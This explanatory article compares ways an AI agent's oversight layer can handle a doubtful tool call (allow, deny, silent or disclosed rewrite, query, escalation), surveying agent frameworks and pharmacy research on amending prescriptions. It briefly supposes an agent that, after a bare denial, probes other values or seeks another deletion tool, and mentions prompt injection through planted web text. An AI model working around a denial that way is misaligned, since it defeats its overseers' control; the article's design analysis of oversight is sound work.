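# Should oversight layers silently rewrite an AI agent's actions or stop and query?

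## What can an oversight layer do with an action it thinks is wrong?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. It can delete files, send messages, query databases and run programs, and it may take hundreds of such steps with nobody watching. Organisations that deploy agents often put a layer between the model and its tools to check each action before it takes effect. This layer may consist of fixed rules, a second AI model, a pause for a person to review the request, or some mixture.

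When an oversight layer doubts an action, it can stop the action, correct it with or without telling the agent, or return it with a question. Pharmacists have long faced the same choice with doubtful prescriptions, and researchers have studied what they do. No study found so far directly compares silent correction with querying, in pharmacies or in agents, so the evidence for either policy is indirect.

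### From request to action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program that describes the available tools and scans the model's output for a *tool call*, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. The program runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. Before each new step, the model rereads the conversation, including its own earlier calls. The conversation is the agent's record of what it did, and in many set-ups its only memory of it.

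A *gate* is an oversight layer that inspects a tool call before it runs and decides what happens to it. At that point there are two copies of the call, one in the agent's record and one on its way to the tool. A gate that changes a call normally changes only the second copy.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to free disk space by deleting old backups. The folder holds 90 daily backups, aged 1 to 90 days. Company policy protects every backup up to 30 days old, so the age limit must be at least 30. The agent calls `delete_files(older_than_days=3)`, which would delete 87 backups, including 27 protected ones. Changing the 3 to 30 would delete only the 60 unprotected backups.

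A gate that catches the 3 can respond in six ways. It can *allow* the call anyway. It can issue a *bare denial*, which stops the call and reports only that it did not run. A *silent rewrite* changes the 3 to 30 and lets the call proceed without telling the agent. A *disclosed rewrite* makes the same change but tells the agent what changed and why. A *query* holds the call and returns it to the agent with a reason or a question, such as whether there is a reason to use 3 when policy protects backups for 30 days. An *escalation* also holds the call, but asks a person to decide.

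The table follows the backup call through each response. Its last column assumes an agent that summarises its own record faithfully.

| Response | What runs | What the agent's record then contains | What the agent would tell its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call with 3; 87 backups go | The call with 3; 87 files deleted | It deleted backups older than three days. True, and 27 protected backups are gone |
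| Bare denial | Nothing | The call with 3; a notice that it did not run | It could not delete the backups. True, with no reason |
| Silent rewrite | The call with 30; 60 backups go | The call with 3; 60 files deleted | It deleted backups older than three days. False |
| Disclosed rewrite | The call with 30; 60 backups go | The call with 3; a note giving the change and the policy; 60 files deleted | It deleted backups older than 30 days, because policy protects newer ones. True |
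| Query | Nothing at first, then whatever the agent sends next, probably 30 | The call with 3; the gate's reason; a new call with 30; 60 files deleted | It deleted backups older than 30 days, because policy protects newer ones. True |
| Escalation | Nothing until the person answers | The call with 3, still pending | It is waiting for approval. True |

Only the silent rewrite makes a faithful agent mislead its user. The record shows that the agent asked to delete files older than three days and that the tool reported success, so an honest summary of the record is wrong. A user who believes those files are gone will not look for a two-week-old backup when they need one. Someone who later reads the conversation will find a policy violation that never took place. The agent can also notice the mismatch during the run. If it lists the folder to check its work, it finds 27 backups that its call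 should have removed, and calling the tool again is a sensible next step. Whether the rewrite stays hidden depends on the tool, since a result that reads "60 files older than 30 days deleted" would reveal the change.

If the layer denies an action without explanation, the record is accurate but omits the reason. The agent cannot tell whether the layer blocked the action because of the number, the folder or the fact that it deletes files at all. It might abandon a job that policy permits, try 7 and then 14, or look for another tool that deletes files. Researchers have begun to measure which of these responses models choose.

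Escalation leaves open what happens when nobody answers. For agents doing authorised security work, *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends failing closed, meaning that the action does not run if the review times out. If the person does answer and changes the 3 to 30, someone still has to decide whether to tell the agent.

### Who picks the number, and who hears about it

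Correcting an action involves deciding what the new action should be and who is told about the change. The oversight layer, the agent or a person can choose the new action. In both a silent rewrite and a disclosed rewrite, the oversight layer chooses it, but only a disclosed rewrite tells the agent. A query also informs the agent, but leaves the choice to the agent or a person.

Most of the arguments apply to only one of these decisions. Speed and certainty that the policy holds are reasons to let the gate pick the number, but they don't justify silence, since a one-line note adds very little delay. Silence can also lead to false reports, which a note addresses while still letting the gate make the correction. There are some arguments for silence, however. A note might distract the model, and if an attacker has taken control of the agent through text planted in a web page, explaining the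 rule helps the attacker get round it.

The argument for a query is that the agent may have information the gate lacks. Suppose the operator had asked for the removal of anything older than three months, and the agent put a 3 into a field that counts days. The right value is then about 90, which would delete nothing in this folder. A gate that substitutes 30 satisfies the policy but destroys sixty backups that the operator wanted to keep. If the gate disclosed the substitution, the agent would learn of the loss only after it had happened, whereas a query would let the agent reread its instructions first. However, a query adds at least one more step and leaves the correction to the agent, which has already made one mistake.

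### What current frameworks permit, and what the model sees

The 2026 manuals for agent frameworks describe quite different defaults. They show what the software permits, but not how often developers use an option or how models react to it.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets developers register *hooks*, small programs that run at fixed points in a session. One kind runs before every tool call. According to Anthropic, it can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that another program can resume it later. It can also return a field named `updatedInput`, which replaces the call's arguments. For the backup call, a hook would return "allow" and an `updatedInput` with `older_than_days` set to 30.

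The fields the developer fills in determine what Claude then learns. Claude sees the reason attached to a denial, but the reason attached to an "allow" goes only to a debug log. A developer who changes the 3 and writes "backups must stay for 30 days" in the reason field has therefore still rewritten the call silently. To disclose the change, the developer has to put the explanation in a separate, optional field, whose text reaches Claude alongside the tool's result. The hook can also combine new arguments with "ask", which shows the user the modified call and escalates the decision to them.

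Anthropic gives human reviewers the same power in its kit for building other agents on Claude. In May 2026, its guide *Handle approvals and user input* described what happens when a reviewer approves a call with changes: "Claude sees the result but isn't told you changed anything." The sample code there redirects commands from a computer's temporary folder to a restricted subfolder. Anthropic still listed the option in November 2026. The guide also describes blocking a call and suggesting an alternative. If Claude tries to delete files, for example, the message can ask for a compressed archive instead, and Claude works out how to proceed. In the terms used above, this is a query with a proposed correction.

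Claude Code's auto mode can turn a silent rewrite into something closer to a query. In this mode, a reviewer program on Anthropic's servers takes over much of the approving that a user would otherwise do. It reviews the call as Claude wrote it, so a hook that alters the arguments afterwards would send an unreviewed action to the tool. According to Anthropic, if the hook returns new arguments without a decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call and tell Claude that a hook altered it. Claude can then issue the changed call itself, which puts the new arguments in the agent's record. The server reviews that call, and the software drops any further change from the hook. However, in the sessions where Claude gets this explanation, many hooks can still change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial. The mechanism is meant to ensure that the executed call matches the reviewed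 one, which is a narrower purpose than honest reporting.

LangChain, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, discloses edits by default. Its *Human-in-the-loop* describes a pause in which a reviewer can approve a call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in the tool's place. After an edit, the model receives the tool's result preceded by a note that "a human reviewer replaced this tool call before it ran". The note also says that the call in the model's record is not the one that executed, tells the model not to repeat the original, and gives the arguments that ran instead. In the backup case, the agent would read the 30 soon after its own 3. The default note falls a little short of a disclosed rewrite because it gives no reason for the change, so the agent could report what happened but not why. Developers can substitute their own text or remove the note entirely,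 which makes the edit silent.

LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. Developers can forbid editing for particular tools, and the sample configuration lets reviewers only approve or reject database commands. If a reviewer rejects a call without a message, the model receives default text saying that the tool did not run and instructing it not to retry the same call unless the user asks. The model receives a "respond" message as a successful tool result, so a reviewer who used that option to refuse the deletion would leave a record in which the deletion appears to have succeeded.

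OpenAI's documentation of its agent kit describes no equivalent of an edit. Its approvals pause a run until a person or a policy approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's reference lists three outcomes for its tool guardrails, which check a call's arguments automatically: allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or halt the run with an error. A separate guardrails package rejects a violating call by default and lets the agent continue so that it can "explain the issue to the user". Under these controls, the agent has to propose the 30 itself in a new call. Developers can still build silent rewriting into the tools they write. For example, a `delete_files` function could raise every value below 30 to 30 without any gate.

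The word "rewrite" can mean something else in a settings file. LiteLLM, a gateway that relays requests from applications to many companies' models, offers two ways to handle a disallowed tool, "block" and "rewrite". LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo when policy denies the weather tool. Under "block", the application receives an error that names the denied tool. Under "rewrite", it receives an ordinary text answer with no tool call, saying that the model has no real-time internet access. The setting therefore replaces the reply instead of correcting the tool call. The rules in the example match only the names of tools, so they could forbid `delete_files` but could not change a value in a call from 3 to 30. LiteLLM does not explain how it produces the substitute answer. The sample answer is also a small reporting failure, because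 it cites a lack of internet access when a policy rule had denied the weather tool that the request offered.

Several other products let someone alter a call's arguments, within limits set by their design. In Haystack, an open-source framework from deepset, a person can confirm a call, reject it with feedback, or modify its parameters. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, includes "modify" among its approval choices, but UK AISI's *Tool Approval* notes that one human-approval interface cannot offer it because the operator has no way to enter a changed call. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* describes a cruder edit, a filter that drops chosen fields from a call before it goes out. If the filter dropped the age limit from the backup call, the call would become `delete_files()`, which might delete every backup in the folder, depending on the tool's default.

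An oversight layer can also change an action on its way to a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Developers can add *interceptors*, programs that handle each message in transit. LangChain's interceptors can override the tool's name and arguments. A session at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) presented a proposal to build interceptors into the protocol. Slides by Bloomberg (2026) divide them into mutators, which change messages, and validators, which check them. Outgoing messages pass through the mutators first, so the validators check the version that will run. Claude Code likewise applies its permission rules after the arguments have been changed.

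Checking the altered version protects the policy but does not inform the agent of the change. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, would let a policy layer pass, mutate or reject a message. It would require the layer to log its decisions but not to notify the agent's side. In some of the arrangements the draft defines, the intermediary is invisible to the application running the agent, so the application could not correct the record even if its developers wanted it to. Practice is still unsettled. Gaikwad surveyed twelve existing intermediaries early in 2026 and found no two that a user could swap without changing configuration.

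### Why compare a gate with a pharmacist?

Like an oversight layer, a pharmacist checks an order that someone else wrote before it takes effect. The *prescriber*, usually a doctor, corresponds to the agent, and the prescription to the tool call. If a dose looks implausible, the pharmacist can refuse to dispense it, change it, or call the prescriber. An *amendment* is a change the pharmacist makes without first asking the prescriber, who may or may not hear of it afterwards. A *clarification* is a query to the prescriber before the pharmacist changes or dispenses anything. A *standing permission* falls between the two. It is a rule agreed in advance that lets the checker make a listed kind of change without asking each time. In software, a standing permission could let a gate raise any backup limit below 30 to 30.

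Knowledge is also divided similarly in the two settings. The pharmacist knows the drugs and the rules, while the prescriber has examined the patient and may have intended the unusual dose. If the pharmacist changes the prescription without telling anyone, the prescriber's notes still show the old dose, just as the agent's record still shows its 3.

The comparison has limits. A model can answer a query in seconds, whereas a doctor may be with another patient or off shift, so pharmacy findings about delay should apply poorly to agents. A doctor who hears of a mistake can also remember it next month, but an agent often starts its next session without the correction unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Finally, a pharmacist is a trained professional, while a gate may be a ten-line script. Findings about how often expert checkers correct wrongly deserve more attention, since many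 gates will have far less expertise.

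## When may a pharmacist change a prescription without asking the prescriber?

A pharmacist may change a prescription without asking the prescriber only within limits that lawmakers, regulators or hospitals have set in advance, and these vary widely. In the UK, community pharmacists must usually supply exactly what the prescription names. Ontario lets pharmacists alter doses, but in a hospital a committee must approve the practice first. In the United States the rules depend on the state, and hospitals add written policies that let pharmacists make certain changes on their own. Pharmacists are generally expected to record a change, but the rules on telling the prescriber are much less consistent.

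### The UK: exact supply, with a few exceptions

Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, pharmacists may supply prescription-only medicines only "in accordance with a prescription" from an authorised prescriber. This is usually read strictly. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pharmacist flexibilities* (2025), a draft assessment of a proposed change in the law, community pharmacists must match the product, quantity, strength and form prescribed. A pharmacist who has only 50 mg tablets therefore can't normally use them to fill a prescription for 100 mg tablets, even though two would give the same dose.

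One exception lets a pharmacist supply up to 10% more or less than the prescribed quantity if that means the patient gets an unopened pack. Separate exceptions cover the epilepsy drug valproate and packs that are hard to split, such as inhalers. During some shortages the health service also publishes a *serious shortage protocol*, which gives pharmacies standing permission to dispense an alternative medicine or quantity, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Medicine supply management* (2026) explains.

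Outside those exceptions, a pharmacist who has run out of a medicine can order it for the next working day, look for another pharmacy that has it, or contact the prescriber about an alternative, all of which take time. A two-year-old died of sepsis after stock shortages delayed a course of antibiotics, and the coroner raised concerns that pharmacists could not substitute a different strength. The government committed to exploring more flexible rules in its March 2025 reply, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Consultation on prescription flexibility expected 'by summer 2025', government says* (2025).

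The Department of Health and Social Care's *Enabling pharmacist flexibilities when dispensing medicines* (September 2025) proposed letting community pharmacists supply a different strength or form of the same medicine. They could do so only if the pharmacy was out of stock, the patient needed the medicine urgently, and waiting for the exact product was impracticable. "Urgently" is fairly broad here, since it includes serious inconvenience to the patient. The pharmacist could supply 24 tablets of 50 mg instead of 12 tablets of 100 mg, or tablets instead of capsules, but the patient would still get the same drug at the same dose.

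On 28 November 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with the change. The consultation drew 335 responses, and 92% of respondents agreed that more flexibility would support better patient-centred care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pharmacy shake-up to save patients repeat trips for medicines* (2026). Parliament still has to amend the 2012 regulations, so the old rule applies as of early December 2026.

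The new power will not let pharmacists replace a branded product with a generic one, or one drug with another. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government opens consultation on giving pharmacists greater dispensing flexibilities* (2025) reported that the proposal also left out unlicensed medicines and most controlled drugs (those in schedules 2 to 4 of the five legal categories). In the same journal's *Community pharmacists should be able to amend prescriptions, says RPS*, the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body, called the omission of generic substitution a "missed opportunity". Under these limits, pharmacists can change which tablets they supply, but not the drug or dose the prescriber chose.

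### Ontario: a broader power that hospitals must approve

Canadian rules differ by province. In Alberta, pharmacists with an additional authorisation can prescribe independently. Ontario pharmacists cannot, but they may renew a prescription or *adapt* it by changing the drug's dose, form, schedule or route of administration. Vuong, Bhojwani and colleagues (2021), in *Prescription Modification by Pharmacists in a Hospital Setting*, give the example of enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If the patient's kidneys are working poorly, the pharmacist lowers the daily injection from 40 mg to 30 mg. The UK proposal would not allow this kind of change to the treatment itself.

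Adaptation does not cover replacing a drug with a chemically different one, even if clinicians regard the two as equivalent. Ontario pharmacists also may not modify prescriptions for narcotics, controlled drugs or targeted substances, another legal category of restricted medicines.

The provincial power isn't enough in a hospital, because Ontario's Public Hospitals Act requires each hospital's medical advisory committee to approve what its pharmacists do. When Vuong and colleagues wrote, pharmacists in most Ontario hospitals still contacted the prescriber, suggested a change and wrote the resulting verbal order in the patient's chart. A minority of hospitals had blanket policies that let pharmacists adapt, stop, hold or renew orders without the prescriber's approval or signature.

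Vuong and colleagues surveyed 936 hospital pharmacists between May and July 2019 to find out whether they felt ready for this, and 271 (29%) replied. Of those, 56 (20.7%) worked under a broad policy for modifying prescriptions. That figure is a share of pharmacists, not hospitals, and pharmacists who liked the idea may have been more willing to answer.

When asked how sure they were that they could do various parts of the job, the respondents averaged 5.2 out of 7, which corresponds to "quite sure". They averaged 5.8 for changing an order in a clinical area they knew, but only 3.2 for an area they didn't know. They were also surer about drugs that a patient already took at home (5.3) than about treatments started in hospital (4.5). They gave their highest score, 6.0, to documenting the reasons for a change.

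Two further scales covered the pharmacists' work environment. Staffing, workload, technology and similar conditions averaged 3.3 out of 5, meaning that they neither helped nor hindered. Relationships with prescribers, nurses and other staff averaged 4.2, or "weak support". Pharmacists whose hospitals already had a broad policy reported more support from prescribers than the rest did (4.6 against 4.0) and somewhat more confidence in unfamiliar clinical areas (3.6 against 3.1). The survey can't show whether practice under such a policy builds trust or whether hospitals where doctors already trusted the pharmacists were more likely to adopt one. It also measured the pharmacists' confidence but not their accuracy.

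The survey also asked open questions. Over half of the 594 comments about benefits to the pharmacist's own practice concerned efficiency, including less work and resolving drug problems faster, and a quarter concerned better patient care. Of the 461 comments about possible problems, 35% described pharmacists making inappropriate changes, often because they had incomplete information about the patient. One respondent wrote that pharmacists "are not trained to assess patients". Another 30% described miscommunication within the care team, and 26% described conflict. One pharmacist wrote that doctors at their hospital "view us as a threat".

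Some respondents raised the lack of a double-check. Normally the doctor writes an order and the pharmacist checks it. When the pharmacist writes the new order, no second person checks it unless the hospital arranges for one.

### Why correct one wrong dose and query another?

Vuong and colleagues' examples of modifications include two that look similar at first. In one, a prescriber orders 150 mg of risedronate, a drug for weak bones, to be taken daily, and the pharmacist changes "daily" to "monthly". In the other, the order is for 25 mg of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, every day, but the medication history compiled by the pharmacist shows a dose of 2.5 mg. The pharmacist holds this order and reviews it with the doctor.

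Both orders look like slips, and in both the pharmacist has a good idea of what the prescriber meant. Vuong and colleagues don't explain why the two are treated differently, but a likely reason is that the risedronate order contradicts itself. The 150 mg tablet is a monthly product, so a pharmacist can see the mistake without knowing anything about the patient. The main alternative is that the prescriber wanted a daily tablet and wrote the wrong strength. Daily tablets contain 5 mg, which is also 150 mg over 30 days, so a wrong guess would do little harm.

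The olanzapine order contains no such contradiction. A daily dose of 25 mg is above the usual maximum of 20 mg, but doctors sometimes exceed the maximum, and a patient may be in hospital because the old dose stopped working. The history shows what the patient was taking before, but not what the doctor wants now. If the doctor intended a large increase, a pharmacist who changed the order back to 2.5 mg would leave a very ill patient on a tenth of the intended dose. If the doctor misplaced a decimal point, filling the order as written would give the patient ten times too much. Holding the order avoids both errors but causes a delay.

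The agent's request to delete backups older than 3 days is closer to the olanzapine order, because company policy shows that the 3 is wrong but doesn't show what the operator wanted.

Some rows in the list don't fit this explanation neatly. One order names an inhaler, Flovent, without a strength, and the pharmacist fills in 250 micrograms. Flovent comes in several strengths, so the pharmacist must have got the number from somewhere else, perhaps the patient's history, but Vuong and colleagues don't give the source. In another row, the doctor orders a pneumonia vaccine that the patient has recently received. The pharmacist cancels it, but only after confirming the earlier dose with the patient's prescriber in the community, who didn't write the order.

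### How a standing permission works

American states set their own rules on altering prescriptions. In Wisconsin, a pharmacist must document any alteration that modifies the "original intent" of a prescription. The record must name the pharmacist responsible and the practitioner, or the practitioner's delegate, who authorised the change (Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, 2025), so the pharmacist needs permission to make it. The rule's definitions don't include "original intent", so pharmacists have to judge which changes count. In February 2025, a committee of the state's pharmacy board was considering whether to revise the rule, and the drafting notes raised New Mexico's wording and greater pharmacist discretion as possibilities.

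Hospitals can grant the permission in bulk. The University of Toledo Medical Center's *Therapy Management by the Pharmacist* (2022) lists changes that pharmacists there may make without consulting the doctor each time. The hospital's medical executive committee approved the policy in September 2022 and set a review for September 2025. Some of the entries are almost mechanical. A pharmacist may adjust a dose by up to 5%, for example, so an order for 1,000 mg could become anything from 950 to 1,050 mg. Others depend on facts about the patient:

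| Order or situation | What the pharmacist does | Exceptions and checks |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate-release tablet that the pharmacy doesn't stock | Switches to the liquid form at an equivalent dose | A liquid equivalent has to exist |
| An intravenous drip that nobody has used for over 48 hours | Stops the order | None listed |
| Vitamin and mineral supplements | Stops them for the hospital stay but keeps them on the list of home medicines | Pregnancy, malnutrition, alcohol dependence, iron, and one vitamin product for kidney patients |
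| Sildenafil, as a "lifestyle" drug | Stops it for the stay but keeps it on the home list | The patient takes it for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs |
| A heparin drip (a blood thinner) after continuous dialysis ends | Stops the drip | The pharmacist first confirms that it has no other purpose and that the patient has suitable protection against clots |
| Cancer drugs by mouth, continued from home without a cancer specialist's order | Asks a cancer specialist to authorise them | If none is available, the ordering doctor consults the outpatient prescriber |

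Under the sildenafil entry, a pharmacist may have to stop one patient's order and leave another's identical order alone because the patients take the drug for different reasons. A pharmacist who can't find out the reason can't apply the permission safely. Toledo handles this with a general rule that if any criterion is questionable, or the pharmacist can't evaluate it, the pharmacist makes no change and sends the doctor a recommendation or a question.

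Risedronate is an oral bisphosphonate, and Toledo's pharmacists may stop those drugs during an admission while keeping them on the home list. They could have stopped the risedronate order, and nobody would have had to work out the right schedule for the hospital stay.

When the criteria are met, the pharmacist enters the new order in the electronic record under the name of the attending physician or, for some consultations, the physician who requested the pharmacist's help. The order is labeled "per protocol, no co-signature". The pharmacist also logs the activity in the pharmacy's software and flags it for follow-up if necessary. The doctor's name can therefore appear on an order the doctor has never seen, and the label distinguishes it from one the doctor wrote.

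### Does anyone have to tell the prescriber?

The rules and policies that address records either require a record of the change or propose requiring one. None of them presents silent rewriting as good practice. But a record does not by itself notify the prescriber, who may not see the change in the chart for some time.

*Pharmacist Driven Intravenous (IV) to Oral (PO) Conversion Protocol* (Unruh and Go, 2024) describes how pharmacists at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The protocol covers seven drugs and gives the equivalent doses. For example, 400 mg of intravenous ciprofloxacin every 12 hours becomes 500 mg by mouth twice a day. The patient must be improving, have had intravenous treatment for more than 48 hours, and be able to absorb drugs by mouth or feeding tube. The pharmacist must first notify the prescriber, by phone,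 message or in person, that the patient is eligible, and then write a note in the chart showing that the criteria are met before replacing the order.

This is a disclosed rewrite, since the protocol doesn't make the pharmacist wait for the prescriber's consent. But the prescriber gets notice before the change and so has a chance to object. The notes that agent frameworks attach to an edited call usually arrive with the result, after the action has run.

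Unruh and Go also leave out some changes that pharmacists could probably make safely. They note that evidence supports oral treatment for certain blood and bone infections, but they exclude these because switching to it often requires a discussion with the prescriber.

Toledo's policy has no separate step for notifying the doctor of a listed change, though a doctor who opens the chart can see the "per protocol" label. That puts the practice somewhere between a disclosed rewrite and a silent one. The doctors have at least had the chance to learn in advance which changes to expect. Wisconsin's rule, by contrast, requires someone on the prescriber's side to authorise a change to the intent of the prescription, so that person knows beforehand. Two hospitals and one state are a small sample of American practice, though, and other places may handle notice differently.

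In the UK, the 2025 proposal called for a record like the one pharmacists make for an emergency supply. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the government also asked whether to create a separate duty to notify the prescriber or leave the decision to the pharmacist's judgement. In its draft assessment, the Department of Health and Social Care had already warned that letting pharmacists switch strengths and forms without any conditions would make prescribers less certain what their patients had received and a second clinical check less likely.

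The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for family doctors, supported substitution in its response to the consultation, provided the pharmacist communicates it clearly to GPs and the wider care team (RCGP, 2025). It also insisted that the new process shouldn't add to GPs' administrative load, and suggested a standard digital record that pharmacies could share with the prescriber.

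The RCGP also pointed out that the patient and other pharmacists need to know about a change, not just the prescriber. Suppose a prescription calls for one 20 mg tablet of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, each day, and the pharmacy has only 10 mg tablets. The pharmacist can supply twice as many tablets with an instruction to take two a day. A patient who is used to taking one and doesn't hear about the change may keep taking one and get half the dose. The same can happen if a second pharmacist hands over the bag without noticing the switch. The RCGP therefore proposed an extra label and a prompt at the counter.

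Vuong and colleagues describe what pharmacists in Ontario may change but not the regulator's rules on notification, so their paper can't show whether the law there requires disclosure. Pharmacists did see the problem. In their comments on miscommunication, they mentioned pharmacists who communicate a change poorly and prescribers who fail to note one.

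## How often do pharmacists correct without asking, and how often are they wrong?

At an English teaching hospital in 2008, pharmacists corrected about five in six of the faulty discharge orders they found, without consulting a doctor. Nobody knows how many of those corrections were wrong, because the pharmacists themselves helped decide what counted as a fault. Other studies of pharmacists' own mistakes have mostly found few, but they rarely measure the mistakes that matter most for silent correction.

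A checker who can change orders may miss a fault, change a correct order, or replace one fault with another. In the backup example, a gate that lets the 3 through misses a fault. A gate that raises the 3 to 30 changes a correct call if the operator had a valid exemption from the 30-day policy, and replaces one fault with another if the operator wanted 90. A checker who only asks questions can still miss faults, but asking about a correct order leaves it intact.

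### Four weeks on the wards

When patients leave hospital, a doctor lists the medicines they should take at home. Abdel-Qader, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge*, studied a 904-bed hospital in north-west England where doctors wrote these lists on a computer but kept inpatient charts on paper. The doctor copied each treatment from the chart, choosing drugs from a menu, and a pharmacist then checked the list against the chart. A pharmacist who found a problem could call the prescriber, or could change the order directly if they covered the ward and had a complete picture of the patient's condition.

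The researchers searched computer records from four weeks of 2008 on the medical and elderly-care wards. They looked for orders that a doctor had entered and a pharmacist had stopped, and for missing medicines that a pharmacist had added. Within days, one researcher met the pharmacists to go through the changes and ask whether they had spoken to a doctor first. The doctors didn't know about the study.

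Of 7,920 orders for 1,038 patients, the researchers counted 630 (8.0%) as erroneous, including 208 that the doctor had left out altogether. The errors affected about one patient in five. Pharmacists dealt with 524 of the 630 (83.2%) without consulting a doctor and consulted one about the other 106. They acted on 70% of the faulty orders within 24 hours.

The 83.2% is a rate of amendment, so the rate of silent correction can't be higher. Abdel-Qader and colleagues counted a change as independent whether or not the pharmacist told the doctor afterwards, and they don't say how often pharmacists did. The computer also required anyone who stopped an order to enter a reason, so a doctor who went back to the record could have found it.

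Pharmacists said they made changes independently when they had the patient's clinical data and enough time to check it. It helped to be on the ward, where they could keep up with the medical team's plans, and to have a good relationship with the prescriber. They also didn't want to bother doctors with trivial slips. One mentioned a nasal spray that the patient used only in summer. Most said they would call about a wrong dose, a drug that was unsafe for the patient, a new medicine started at discharge or a serious condition. One pharmacist said of aspirin, warfarin or a blood pressure drug, "I would not just say, oh it's obvious."

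The counts suggest that in practice pharmacists corrected much more than minor errors on their own. The study's raters classed only 131 of the 630 faulty orders as minor, 481 as significant and 18 as serious, so at least 393 of the pharmacists' 524 independent corrections were of significant or serious errors. There were also about 120 dosage errors, more than the total number of consultations, so pharmacists must have corrected some doses without a call.

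The paper chart probably explains much of their confidence. If a drug was on the chart but missing from the discharge list, the chart showed the pharmacist what the doctors had been giving the patient. The raters also attributed 44.3% of the faulty orders to the computer system, meaning that a doctor writing by hand would have been less likely to make them. A pharmacist who corrects a copying error by checking the original guesses much less than one who judges a dose from general knowledge. A gate that receives only a tool call, without the operator's instructions, has no original to check it against.

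### Why the study can't count wrong corrections

An order entered the study only if a pharmacist had acted on it. That pharmacist first judged whether there had been an error and how serious it was, then discussed any disagreement with the researcher until they agreed. The independent rater was a senior pharmacist. No doctor took part in the rating, and the researchers acknowledge that including one might have changed the results.

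Suppose a doctor deliberately left a drug off the discharge list because the patient no longer needed it, but didn't update the chart. A pharmacist who added it back would have changed a correct order. Unless the pharmacist later realised the mistake, the study would have recorded it as a doctor's omission that the pharmacist had corrected. The researchers classed only 11 of the 675 interventions as unrelated to a prescribing error, and nothing in the paper indicates that even those were pharmacists' mistakes.

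There is slightly more evidence about faults the pharmacists missed. The researchers checked a sample of about 120 orders that no pharmacist had altered and found no errors. But the sample is small. Even if they had drawn it at random, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.5%, or around 180 missed errors across the roughly 7,300 orders that doctors entered and pharmacists left alone. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which a second check by the lead investigator revealed more than a third of the errors.

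### Missed faults are hard to see

Most counts of prescribing errors in pharmacy research depend on somebody noticing the error. Tully and Buchan (2009) recorded what pharmacists found during routine work on 38 randomly chosen days at another large hospital in north-west England. The pharmacists identified 3,455 errors in 33,012 new orders. The researchers wanted to know whether workload, seniority and the stage of a patient's stay affected how many errors pharmacists identified. But a low count could mean either that doctors had prescribed well or that pharmacists had missed errors. Estimates of the share of ordering errors that nurses and pharmacists catch range from 30% to 70%.

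Researchers studied the mistakes pharmacists made while verifying orders at a large medical centre in Houston. They found 92 error events in 1,887,751 orders, or about five per 100,000. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on the Houston data, explains that the errors came from the hospital's voluntary reporting system. Somebody had to notice and report each mistake, so the true number can only be higher.

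The Houston data are more useful on workload. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders in a shift, 8.44 for 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. Some increase is inevitable because more orders give more chances for error, but the middle range covers about twice as many orders as the lowest and has more than three times the error rate. Software doesn't tire like this, but a person who approves an agent's calls might.

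### Errors in orders that pharmacists write

Some hospitals let pharmacists write discharge orders, so researchers can count pharmacists' errors the same way they count doctors' errors. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* reports results from a 1,000-bed London teaching hospital where pharmacists write 75–80% of these orders. The pharmacist re-enters the medicines from the patient's stay, talks to the patient, nurse and doctor, and checks the patient's medication history. A doctor still has to check and sign the order.

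Trainee pharmacists reviewed 509 of these prescriptions from late 2013 and early 2014, comparing each with the medication history, the inpatient chart and the final document the doctor signed. When they found a discrepancy, a senior pharmacist decided whether it was an error. The 51 pharmacists had written 4,258 orders and made ten errors, a rate of 0.2%. Most were omissions. An independent pharmacist thought one of them, the omission of a diabetic patient's regular medicine, could have caused temporary harm, but a doctor rated none of the ten as potentially harmful.

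Comparing the list with the doctor's signed version is a strength, because some of the doctor's corrections would show up as discrepancies. But if a doctor asked for a change before the pharmacist printed the list, the researchers wouldn't have seen it. Earlier data from the same hospital put the error rate at 9% of doctors' orders, but those data came from paper charts. The hospital introduced computer ordering at the same time as the pharmacists' service, and the researchers say a direct before-and-after comparison would be inappropriate.

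Smaller studies have also found low error rates when pharmacists manage discharge. Butler, Collins and McCarthy (2021), in *Extending Pharmacy Services to the Point of Discharge*, reviewed patients' charts before and after a hospital introduced a pharmacist-led service. Errors fell from 22 orders (10%) to 2 (1%). In an American pilot that the London study describes, Chantelois and Suzuki (2003) had doctors and pharmacists review each other's discharge orders. The reviewers left the dose and frequency unchanged in 96% of the pharmacists' orders but only 56% of the doctors'. The pharmacists were not judging their own work, but the doctors would also have found fewer mistakes if they had checked less carefully.

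This shows that pharmacists can produce accurate lists when they have good records and time to consult people, but not how accurately they override somebody else's decision. A pharmacist who copies a correct chart into the computer adds a correct order to the count without having to decide whether a strange dose was deliberate.

### Pharmacist prescribers and doctors

UK pharmacists with extra training can also prescribe independently. *An investigation into prescribing errors made by independent pharmacist prescribers* (Turner, Kennedy and Barrowcliffe, 2020) compared them with doctors on the adult wards of a large NHS trust in May 2018. Pharmacists who volunteered to collect data recorded 5,840 prescribed items and any errors in them. The pharmacist prescribers made seven errors in 1,026 items (0.7%), while doctors made 472 in 4,814 (9.8%).

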